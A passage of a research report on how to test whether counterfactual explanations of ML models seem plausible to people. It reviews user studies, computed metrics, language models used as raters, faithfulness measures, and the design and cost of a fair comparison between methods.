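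There was also little variation to predict. The same search method had produced every counterfactual. It already aimed for typical members of the new class, and the researchers kept only its valid results. The average overall ratings had a standard deviation of 0.22 on a scale three points long. So a score that is useless for ranking these explanations might still separate them from much worse ones.

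Disagreement between raters lowers the correlations further:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{\text{reliability of the average ratings}}$$

The paper describes the reliability of its averages as modest. If the reliability was 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.35, which isn't significant with 30 counterfactuals.

The biggest problem for this report's question is that people may not have judged plausibility separately from other qualities. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the answers to a set of questions move together, was 0.88, and a single factor accounted for 74% of the variation. Average ratings for plausibility and satisfaction were nearly the same, at 2.15 and 2.18. The question "Is the provided explanation plausible?" is also ambiguous, since people could read it as asking whether such a mushroom might exist or whether the explanation sounds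 right. The study is decent evidence that no common score tracks people's general impression of counterfactuals from this search, but much weaker evidence about plausibility in particular.

### A different distance for each person

Average ratings can also hide differences in what people want. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Firdaus Choudhury and colleagues tested whether a distance measure works better when it is tailored to each person.

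They began with a pilot study of 20 online workers. Each worker read 20 invented loan refusals and chose between two counterfactuals for each. One was closer to the application by ordinary distance. The other was closer by a weighted distance, in which the researchers had decided how hard each feature was to change:

$$d_w(x,x')=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{|x_i-x'_i|}{\text{range}_i}$$

The workers chose the option with the smaller ordinary distance about 64% of the time and the sparser option about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. In every pair, the researchers' weights favoured the option with the larger ordinary distance, so the workers chose the option favoured by the weights only the remaining 36% of the time. Their comments suggested why the weights had failed. For example, one worker would rather move from the private sector to a government job than ask for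 a smaller loan.

The main study gave people their own weights. Of 43 recruits, 41 completed two interviews of about an hour each. On the first day, they chose between two counterfactuals in 25 scenarios, and the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices. This model gives every feature a strength $\beta$ and assumes that the person prefers changing feature $i$ to changing feature $j$ with this probability:

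$$P(i\text{ over }j)=\frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}$$

If income's strength is one higher than education's, the person would choose to change income 73% of the time. The weight in the distance formula is $-\beta$, so the changes people prefer add less to the distance.

The model determines only the differences between strengths, so someone has to choose a zero point, and that choice can change which option is closer. Suppose one option raises income by 30% of its range and another raises the credit score by 15% of its range. If the strengths used as weights are 1 for income and 3 for credit score, the distances are 0.30 and 0.45, so the first option is closer. Adding 3 to both weights leaves every probability in the model unchanged, but the distances become 1.20 and 0.90, so the second option is closer.

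On the second day, participants saw 15 new refusals, again with one option closer by ordinary distance and the other closer by their own weights. They chose the option closer by their own weights 80.2% of the time, and 31 of the 41 people did so in at least 70% of the scenarios. This is the strongest result in the study because weights derived from earlier choices predicted later ones.

The interviewers also looked for limits by gradually increasing the change in an option the participant had accepted, such as from an extra $500 a month to an extra $1,000, until the participant refused or switched to the alternative. One person ruled out any credit score above 780 because it would take years of on-time payments. Another could not imagine earning over 20% more without changing jobs. Whether the numbers were round made no difference.

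Choudhury and colleagues combined these findings in the Acceptability and Weighted Proximity (AWP) model to predict which counterfactual a person will choose. The model first discards any counterfactual that exceeds one of the person's limits, then picks the remaining one with the smallest distance, weighted for that person. They report an accuracy of 84.4%.

That figure comes from 27 correct predictions out of 32, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 68% to 93%. The researchers had 369 scenarios, but in the other 337 the participant found at most one option acceptable, so there was no choice for the second stage to predict. The accuracy therefore doesn't measure how well the first stage predicts refusals. The researchers also designed the model around the same interviews, and they acknowledge that it may fit these participants too closely. Their claim of a 34% improvement over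 ordinary distance appears to compare the 84% with about 63% in the pilot, which used different people and scenarios.

The choices show what people would rather attempt, which isn't quite what they find believable. The researchers also removed counterintuitive suggestions, such as a lower income, before anyone saw the options. And the method still needs 25 answers from each person before it can predict anything.

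### Ratings that predict other ratings

Domnich, Välja and colleagues at the University of Tartu collected a broader set of judgements for *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025). They prepared 30 scenarios, mostly based on the output of real algorithms, and deliberately included bad ones. Some suggested changing a person's age, lowering their education or studying less to get better grades. The team recruited 206 people online and removed ten for careless or suspicious answers. The remaining 196 each rated every scenario on eight qualities.

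Because the scenarios varied so much, average satisfaction ratings ranged from 1.4 to 5.2 on a six-point scale. There was therefore far more variation for a model to predict than in the Bielefeld study.

In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, some of the same researchers used the other seven ratings to predict satisfaction. A linear model explained 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Linear regression still explained 72% when tested on scenarios left out of its training data. The table's third column gives the change in predicted satisfaction for each extra point on a quality, with the others held constant. The last column is from a later test in which a language model graded the same qualities.

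| Quality | What people judged | Effect on satisfaction | Language model's accuracy, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Would the changes bring about the outcome? | 0.36 | 50% |
| Feasibility | Are the changes practical and realistic? | 0.36 | 67% |
| Completeness | Does it sufficiently explain the outcome? | 0.17 | 75% |
| Complexity | Is the level of detail right? | 0.08 | 83% |
| Consistency | Do the parts fit together? | 0.07 | 88% |
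| Fairness | Is it unbiased? | 0.02 | 100% |
| Understandability | Was the wording clear? | −0.07 | 100% |
| Overall satisfaction | Does it explain how to reach a different outcome? | – | 88% |

Trust and feasibility mattered most. The other five qualities alone still explained 58% of the variation, which is possible because the ratings overlap so heavily. People who dislike an explanation tend to rate it low on everything, so part of the 76% probably reflects a general impression that affected all eight of a person's ratings.

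The formula can't replace a user test because its inputs are users' answers, but it is useful for choosing which questions to ask. Trust and feasibility also differ from plausibility. For example, the 50-year-old who would have got his loan at 30 has a believable explanation, but he can't act on it.

The researchers also grouped respondents by their ratings and compared the groups' backgrounds. Medical background (p = 0.016) and experience with machine learning (p = 0.030) differed between groups, while age and education didn't. They conclude that background matters. That may well be true, but they tested six characteristics, and neither difference would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

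### Teaching a language model to grade

Domnich and colleagues tried to predict the ratings with language models, so that human respondents would not be needed. They averaged the answers of the 196 remaining people for each scenario and quality, then sorted the averages into low, medium and high. Thirty scenarios and eight qualities gave 240 grades. Random guessing would get a third of them right.

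GPT-4, given no examples, scored up to 63%. The researchers then trained smaller open models on 80% of the grades and tested them on the rest. In the first test, they held out individual grades, and the best models scored 85%. But a model could have seen the same scenario in training with its grades for other qualities. Grades for different qualities are correlated, so if people found a scenario unfair and inconsistent, they were probably also dissatisfied with it.

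The second test held out six whole scenarios. Accuracy fell only to 81%, and the best model never confused low with high. These results are impressive, but six scenarios are very few. The results for single qualities are even weaker evidence, because each depends on six grades that the model predicted four times.

The model did worst on trust and feasibility, the two qualities that mattered most for satisfaction. For trust, its accuracy on new scenarios stayed at 50% even after training on people's ratings. For feasibility, its accuracy was 96% on scenarios it might have seen before and 67% on scenarios it hadn't. Its perfect result for understandability means less, because people's average ratings for it never fell below 3.9 out of 6.

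Individual ratings can differ from the average, so the researchers also trained a separate version of the model on the ratings of each of four respondents, chosen from groups with different rating habits. Accuracy was 87%, 90% and 90% for three of them and 66% for the fourth. These tests used the easier split, with scenarios that might also have appeared in the training data, and the researchers call their conclusions tentative.

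### Language models instead of participants

Newer models are much more capable than the ones the Tartu team used, and researchers have started to treat them as study participants. Eoin Kenny, one of the 2021 auditors, and two colleagues ran the largest such test, *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026). They adapted five published user studies and gave them to 14 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They tested only whether a model would rank the explanations in the same order as people did, and didn't expect its ratings to equal theirs.

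Their argument for why this might work uses a simple inequality. Let $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ be people's average ratings of two explanations, and let $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_j$ be the model's errors on them. The model is sure to get the order right if

$$|\epsilon_i-\epsilon_j|<|\mu_i-\mu_j|$$

A model that rates every explanation a full point too high still ranks them correctly. Models can get the order wrong when their errors differ between explanations and the gap between people's ratings is small. Across 26 comparisons from four of the studies, more of the models tended to get the order right when the gap between people's ratings was larger (a rank correlation of 0.54).

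In the drink-driving experiment by Warren, Keane and Byrne, one of the five studies, the counterfactual group was the most accurate, followed by the causal group and then the control group. Eight of the 14 models reproduced this order. Three groups can be ranked in six ways, so random answers would have matched the order in two or three models. But the human participants given counterfactuals were not significantly more accurate than those given causal explanations, so that part of the human order may have been due to chance.

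The models also did a different task. Because the models probably knew the formula for blood alcohol, Kenny and colleagues replaced the drinkers with five unnamed variables and an invented rule. This was a sensible way to stop the models from using what they knew, but it makes the result nearly irrelevant to plausibility, because nobody can judge whether a change in "X3" is believable.

A test on loans gave better results. The models rated how willing they would be to carry out 200 plans for getting a refused loan approved. All 14 tended to give lower ratings to plans that required larger changes, with rank correlations from 0.15 to 0.76. According to Kenny and colleagues, people show a similar tendency in a 2024 study by Tomu Tominaga and colleagues. Choudhury and colleagues cite the same study for the opposite finding, that willingness to accept a plan doesn't depend on the size of the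 changes. The two groups may be referring to different ratings, since Tominaga's participants judged both whether the refusal was acceptable and whether they would act. No person rated the 200 plans, so the test can't show whether people and models would favour the same ones.

Language models did badly at predicting people's ratings in a direct comparison on the same explanations. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) tested whether compressing a language model worsens its explanations in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*. They studied counterfactuals, which the models wrote to explain their own decisions by editing a text until their answer changed. Forty-eight people rated the trustworthiness and coherence of explanations from three models, each in one full and three compressed versions. Three other language models then rated explanations from the same 12 versions.

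For counterfactuals, the correlations between the judges' ratings and people's ratings were weak or negative, and none was significant. With only 12 averages, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be significant, so the comparison could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, people found the counterfactuals from the largest uncompressed model the most trustworthy, with an average of 4.30 out of 5, while DeepSeek-R1, one of the judges, gave them 2.20, its second-lowest score of the 12. Two of the judges' ratings were also essentially uncorrelated with each other.

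People's average ratings for trustworthiness ranged from 2.69 to 4.30, a wide spread that casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' suggestion that the differences in quality were too subtle for the judges. The judges were open models, and stronger ones might do better.

Some researchers already use language models in place of human judges. *iFlip* (2026), which presents a method for editing texts, has a language model grade the edits from 1 to 6 for completeness, satisfaction and feasibility, defined word for word as in the Tartu questionnaire. The Tartu results don't show that these grades are right, though, because that questionnaire was about people's income, health and studies, and the best results came from models trained on the answers.

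### Could a fitted model replace new user tests?

Language models can't yet replace user tests, at least for a claim about plausibility. They are weakest on the judgements closest to plausibility, and nobody has shown that they can predict how a new audience would rate a new method's counterfactuals in a new domain. They are probably good enough to weed out obvious failures before a user test. The Tartu model never gave a high grade to an explanation that people had graded low, and it can process thousands of explanations in the time a person needs for 30. Domnich and colleagues and Kenny and colleagues both recommend using language models in addition to user tests, not instead of them.

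A stronger claim would need a much larger validation. Estimating an accuracy of about 81% to within five percentage points would take roughly 240 unseen scenarios, and the Tartu team had six. Some scenarios should come from domains absent from training, such as house prices for a model trained on loans and health. They should also include counterfactuals from methods that make kinds of errors not found in the training data. A model that has learned to give lower scores to changes in age may not have learned to do the same for a house with 2.312 rooms.

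Matching the audience is harder, because a language model is trained on far more text than any loan applicant has read. That text may mention 20-year-olds who earn £36,000 on building sites, even if the applicant has never met one. Prompting the model to answer as the applicant might help, but researchers would have to compare its answers with those of real applicants to find out. Asking the same model 100 times is also no substitute for asking 100 applicants. Kenny and colleagues point out that repeated answers show how much the model's output varies, which may be quite different from how much people vary.

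Accuracy on single explanations is also not enough for comparing methods. In Förster and colleagues' house study, the density search led by only 0.28 points for realism. A language model that rated the density search's houses 0.15 points too low and the other method's 0.15 points too high would reverse the result, even though most of its ratings would look accurate. Researchers could check for this by rerunning that study and others like it with language models as the raters. Unpublished studies would make a better test, since a model may have read the published results.

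Even a rater that passed all these tests could become unreliable once people relied on it. Domnich and colleagues warn that inventors might tune their explanations to get high ratings from the model. If a search generates thousands of candidates and keeps those with the highest predicted ratings, it will tend to select candidates the model overrates. The inventors would then again be testing a method against the same formula it optimizes, and only new ratings from people could reveal the error.

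## What should a test of plausibility include?

The 2021 audit of 100 counterfactual methods ended with a roadmap for testing them. The auditors wanted researchers to find out what people consider a good counterfactual, then agree on a set of computed scores that reflected the answers. The roadmap is still a good starting point, but researchers need to add to it before they can use it to tell which of two methods gives more plausible counterfactuals.

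### The 2021 roadmap

The auditors called for broad user tests in many different domains, since a result about loans may not hold for medical diagnoses. They also wanted narrower experiments on four matters that inventors of methods had mostly decided by intuition:

- which distance measure best matches people's judgements of a good counterfactual
- how many changed features people can comfortably follow in each domain
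- how people react to different types of feature, such as those they can act on, and whether expertise makes a difference
- whether people notice out-of-distribution counterfactuals, and what they think of them

In the meantime, the auditors asked everyone to report four benchmark measures. For proximity, they recommended both L1 and L2 distance, because nobody knew which one matched people's judgements better. For sparsity, they wanted the number of counterfactuals that change one feature, two features and so on up to five. An average doesn't show this spread, since a method that changes one feature half the time and nine features the other half has the same average as one that always changes five.

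Coverage was the third measure, with low sparsity as a rough definition of "good" until researchers had a better one. The auditors suggested reporting the share of bad counterfactuals too, using LOF for now. The fourth measure, relative distance, compares a method's counterfactuals with the real cases in the data:

$$\text{relative distance}=\frac{\text{mean distance from query to the method's counterfactual}}{\text{mean distance from query to its nearest unlike neighbour}}$$

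A value below 1 means that the method's counterfactuals are closer to the queries than real cases are. The next table gives distances for four invented loan applicants.

| Refused applicant | Distance to the method's counterfactual | Distance to the nearest approved customer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 4 | no answer | 7.0 |

The method's counterfactuals are 2.0 away on average and the real customers are 4.0 away, so the relative distance is 0.50. But the method found no counterfactual for applicant 4, who is unusually far from any approved customer. If we leave her out of both averages, the relative distance rises to 2.0 / 3.0, or 0.67. Suppose an improved version finds a counterfactual for her at a distance of 8.0. The relative distance becomes 3.5 / 4.0, or 0.88, which is the worst score even though this version finds a counterfactual for every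 applicant.

This happened in Smyth and Keane's experiments. When their older program tried extra feature values, it found counterfactuals for many more queries, but its average relative distance got worse because the average now included the additional counterfactuals. They also define relative distance differently from the roadmap, dividing by the distance between the two real cases that the program copied from. If the program had built applicant 1's counterfactual from a pair of cases 0.5 apart, her relative distance would be 2.0 by their definition and 0.5 by the roadmap's.

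Smyth and Keane use relative distance as a proxy for plausibility. The auditors were more careful and said researchers still had to test whether being closer than a real case makes a counterfactual better.

### How much of it has happened?

Researchers have since carried out parts of this programme. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* found that distance weights fitted to each person predicted their choices better than ordinary proximity did. This suggests that no single formula suits everyone, although the auditors had hoped to identify the most suitable one. The weak correlations in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* suggest that common scores don't yet have the psychological support that the auditors wanted.

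There has also been some progress on types of feature, including Kirfel and Liefgreen's work on features that people can act on. The question about out-of-distribution counterfactuals is less settled. The players in the Alien Zoo knew too little about shubs to notice anything odd, but Förster and colleagues' students marked down random mixtures of house features, so people notice at least some bad combinations in a familiar domain.

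*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* reports that papers introducing a method generally show it beating earlier ones on selected metrics. The choice of metrics is probably part of the reason the new methods win. The same paper reports that even very similar methods can change quite different features. A comparison therefore has to use the same queries for every method, and enough of them that a few lucky answers don't determine the result.

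### Combining coverage with a user test

None of the four benchmark measures includes people's opinions, so a researcher comparing plausibility has to combine a count of answers with ratings from people. Suppose a bank wants to know which of two methods gives its refused applicants more plausible counterfactuals. Before it starts, it should write down which result would show that one method is better. Otherwise it could look at ten measures afterwards and report the one that favours the method it already uses.

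The bank then draws queries at random from its recent refusals. If staff picked them by hand, they could easily choose applicants whose cases are simple to explain. A public dataset would avoid that problem but might contain few applicants like the bank's own. The bank can draw extra cases from rare groups, such as applicants over 70, and give each of those cases less weight in the overall average.

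Both methods should run on every query with the same model, search time and limits on which features may change. Otherwise one method could win because of an extra rule, as CARE may have done. Both should also supply the same number of counterfactuals per query, preferably one.

The bank counts a failure if a method returns nothing. It also runs the model on each counterfactual and counts a failure if the output doesn't change. Leaving failures out would favor a method that returns nothing for difficult applicants.

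Raters should see every counterfactual in the same wording and layout, in random order, without knowing which method produced it. Otherwise they might prefer the tidier presentation or the method whose name sounds more advanced. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) addressed this risk in *Evaluating XAI*, which compared two styles of explanation for advice on insulin doses. They revised the designs several times with feedback from specialists, and gave participants a usability questionnaire to check whether one style was easier to read.

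Including some real approved customers and some random combinations of features among the counterfactuals helps, as Förster and colleagues did with houses. If raters call 60% of a method's counterfactuals plausible, that is a good result when they call only 70% of the real customers plausible, but a poor one when they call 95% of them plausible. The random combinations show whether the raters are paying attention.

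The wording of the plausibility question matters because people who dislike an explanation tend to give it low marks for everything. The bank could first show the applicant's details and the proposed changes, without the decision, and ask, "Could someone in this person's position realistically have had these details?" It would then reveal the decision and ask how satisfying the explanation is. This way, people annoyed about the refusal would have less reason to mark down a believable situation.

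Finally, the raters should be people like those who will receive the explanations. Van der Waa and colleagues recruited people without diabetes and asked them to imagine having it, because patients' knowledge of the disease varies and some have misconceptions. That was reasonable for a general comparison of explanation styles, and the researchers say that work on a real system should include patients. In a test of plausibility, though, differences in knowledge are part of what researchers need to measure. For example, students might accept a salary as plausible when a refused applicant knows that no local employer pays it.

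### When failures decide the winner

Here are the results of an invented test on 100 refused applications. An "answer" means a valid counterfactual, and it counts as plausible if most of its raters say it is plausible.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 95 | 60 |
| Share of answers that are plausible | 60% | 85% |
| Plausible answers | 57 | 51 |
| Implausible answers | 38 | 9 |
| No answer | 5 | 40 |

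A does better than B if the bank counts failures, because 57 of the 100 applicants get a plausible counterfactual from A and 51 from B. Scoring only the answers would instead put B ahead by 25 percentage points.

Whether A is the better choice depends on how much harm an implausible answer does. A gives 38 implausible answers and B gives nine. Suppose a plausible answer earns one point and an implausible one loses half a point. A then scores 57 − 19 = 38, and B scores 51 − 4.5 = 46.5. The two methods score the same when the penalty for an implausible answer is about a fifth of a point. A bank that can pass unanswered queries to staff might therefore choose B, while a website with no staff might choose A.

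The two percentages also describe different sets of applicants. Suppose A answered all 60 of the queries that B answered, and 45 of those answers were plausible. A's rate for those applicants is then 75%, and B's lead shrinks to ten points. The rest of the gap comes from 35 queries that A attempted and B couldn't answer. A gave plausible answers to only 12 of them.

This suggests using B first and A only when B fails, which would give 51 + 12 = 63 plausible answers, more than either method alone. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* describes a more general version. Its program runs several methods and discards any answer that another answer beats overall. From the rest, it picks the one closest to an imaginary answer with the best value on every measure. Because those measures are computed, people would still have to judge whether the chosen answers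 are plausible.

With only 100 queries, A's lead of six could easily be luck. In the case most favourable to A, A alone gave a plausible answer on 12 queries and B alone on six. Eighteen tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 24% of the time.

### Plausible to people, true of the model

The main objection to testing plausibility is that an explanation can be plausible to people and still give them a false idea of how the model works. Suppose the bank's model has learned to add a lot to the score of anyone with a landline. An applicant could get the loan by earning £10,000 more or by installing a landline. Both counterfactuals are valid, but a test of plausibility would favour the one about income. An auditor who saw only plausible counterfactuals might never learn about the landline, so implausible counterfactuals may be the most informative ones when a model has learned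 something odd.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that a sensible-looking explanation can badly mislead people. They asked 47 law students which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. The students most wanted it to use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court, and most wanted it to ignore race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted.

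Each of 41 students saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. The explanations were sets of rules that gave the same answer as the model on at least 97% of test cases.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Features they wanted | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 9.1% |
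| Explanation 1 | no | no | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | yes | yes | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | no | yes | 88% |

An explanation can leave out race and still agree with the model if other features are closely related to race. The groups were small, probably about ten people each, but a difference between 9.1% and 88% is unlikely to be due to chance. Lakkaraju and Bastani designed these rule sets to mislead, but a counterfactual search that leaves out race could hide the same fault by accident.

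Van der Waa and colleagues found that people also follow advice more often when it comes with an explanation, even though the advice may be wrong. In one of their experiments, 45 people decided whether to take more or less insulin than usual. A simulated system gave them advice that was right two-thirds of the time, which they learned from feedback on 18 practice decisions. In the 30 test decisions, people who saw explanations based on rules (p = 0.049) or examples (p < 0.001) followed the advice more often than people who saw no explanation.

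Participants who saw explanations agreed with the system more often but didn't make significantly more correct decisions. With two options, following wrong advice always means making a wrong decision, so if people agree with the system more often but make no more correct decisions, half of the extra agreement must be with wrong advice. The experiment shows that explanations can persuade people without improving their decisions. It doesn't show that more plausible counterfactuals are more dangerous, because the researchers wrote the explanations themselves and did not vary how plausible they were.

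People may not notice that an explanation has failed to teach them anything. In another experiment by the same researchers, 45 other participants rated how well they understood the system. Their ratings were practically uncorrelated with how well they predicted its advice (r = −0.007).

### Measuring faithfulness separately

The objection is a good reason to measure more than plausibility, and the auditors noted that their roadmap left out fidelity to the model. But validity alone is a weak check. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) trained a simple network on handwritten digits and used three searches to turn a 9 into a 7. The network classified all three results as 7s with high confidence. One was almost indistinguishable from the original 9, one looked like an adversarial perturbation, and only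 the one from Revise looked much like a 7.

Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual faithful if it is consistent with what the model has learned about the new class. To estimate this, they start from random inputs and repeatedly adjust them to raise the model's score for that class, adding a little noise each time. The results are samples of what the model treats as typical. They then compare the counterfactual $x'$ with these samples, $\hat{x}_j$, and with real cases from the class, $x_i$:

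$$\text{unfaithfulness}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert x'-\hat{x}_j\rVert,\qquad \text{implausibility}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x'-x_i\rVert$$

The table gives some of their results on Californian house prices. Lower scores are better. ECCCo, their own search method, penalises counterfactuals that the model itself treats as untypical. They tried it on ordinary networks and on networks with extra training in what real data look like.

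| | Ordinary networks: implausibility | Ordinary networks: unfaithfulness | Networks with extra training: implausibility | Networks with extra training: unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 1.13 | 4.04 | 0.99 | 1.71 |
| Revise | 0.58 | 3.96 | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| ECCCo | 1.94 | 3.69 | 0.69 | 1.40 |

On the ordinary networks, Revise gave the most plausible counterfactuals by this score, while ECCCo gave the most faithful and least plausible. On the networks with extra training, the two methods were almost equally faithful and fairly close in plausibility. On both kinds of network, Revise's counterfactuals were slightly more faithful than those found by searching for the closest counterfactual, so aiming for plausibility doesn't always make an explanation less faithful.

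Like other computed scores, these depend on the distance measure. ECCCo also has an advantage on faithfulness because its search is designed around the same quantity that guides the sampling. The faithfulness score requires access to the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to tiny changes in the input. Researchers therefore can't compute it for decision trees, and outside auditors can't compute it for any model if they can only submit cases and read the answers.

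A test can also use people to check faithfulness, much as Lakkaraju and Bastani did. A bank could build a model with a known fault, such as a bonus for having a landline, and count how many auditors find the fault using each method's counterfactuals. The auditors should be free to look for more than one explanation. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore several explanations of the bail model, only one trusted it.

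How much faithfulness matters depends on what the explanation is for. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, distinguishes explaining a decision from advising someone how to change it. If race was the main reason a bank refused an application, useful advice can't mention it, because the applicant can't change her race. Sullivan considers such advice legitimate as long as the bank makes clear that it doesn't explain the decision. The bank should test the advice by asking applicants whether they could follow it, and test the explanation by checking what people learn from it about the model.

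### Changing the model instead

A more ambitious reply is to train models whose faithful counterfactuals are also plausible. *Counterfactual Training* searches for counterfactuals while the model is learning. It compares each one with a real case from the same class, then adjusts the model so that it rates the real case as more typical and the counterfactual as less typical. As the counterfactuals become more realistic, these two adjustments begin to cancel out. The method also saves unfinished counterfactuals that differ only slightly from the original case and trains the model to give them the original label, which makes tiny changes less likely to cause errors.

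The computed implausibility scores fell on most datasets, but the new models often made valid counterfactuals harder to find. With the same kind of search, the share of valid results fell from 99% to 68% on census data and from 100% to 72% on credit card data. The researchers argue that longer searches would find more valid counterfactuals, and that some of the lost ones were implausible, so losing them does no harm. That may be right, but the loss would matter in the bank's test. If people had found half of the original valid census counterfactuals plausible, they would need to find 73% of the new ones plausible to keep the number of valid and plausible counterfactuals the same.

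The method can also make a model less sensitive to a feature that people can't change. On the credit card data, the model stopped using age. This is better than leaving age out of the explanation while the model still uses it, although other features may carry much of the same information. The method requires someone able and willing to retrain the model, so it can't help an auditor who has to examine a model as it stands. The retrained models' counterfactuals still need to be tested with people.

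### What would it cost?

A full test needs many raters. In the invented comparison, if the pattern most favourable to A continued, the bank would need about 380 queries for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The two methods would give about 590 answers. With five ratings for each answer and 20 answers per rater, the bank would need about 150 people, and more if they often disagreed. A large bank could recruit 150 refused loan applicants, but finding 150 specialists in a rare disease may be impossible.

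Researchers can save money by first removing the worst methods with computed scores or language models. A small user test is also enough to disprove a strong claim. Suppose a method's inventor says that people will find 90% of its counterfactuals plausible, but suitable raters reject five of ten chosen at random. If the claim were true, a result that bad would occur less than 0.2% of the time. Acceptance of all ten would be much weaker evidence for the claim, because the true rate could still be as low as 74%.

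Small tests are also useful for finding confusing wording or a missing unit before a larger study begins. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), 17 people recruited through personal contacts compared counterfactual and causal explanations of confusing events in a smart home. Each person ranked the options in six scenes, which gave 102 rankings. Comparing explanations within each person is efficient, but one person's rankings tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between a person's rankings was 0.3, the 102 rankings would carry about as much information as one ranking each from 41 people. A study of this size could reveal a large preference but would probably miss a difference of a few percentage points between two methods.
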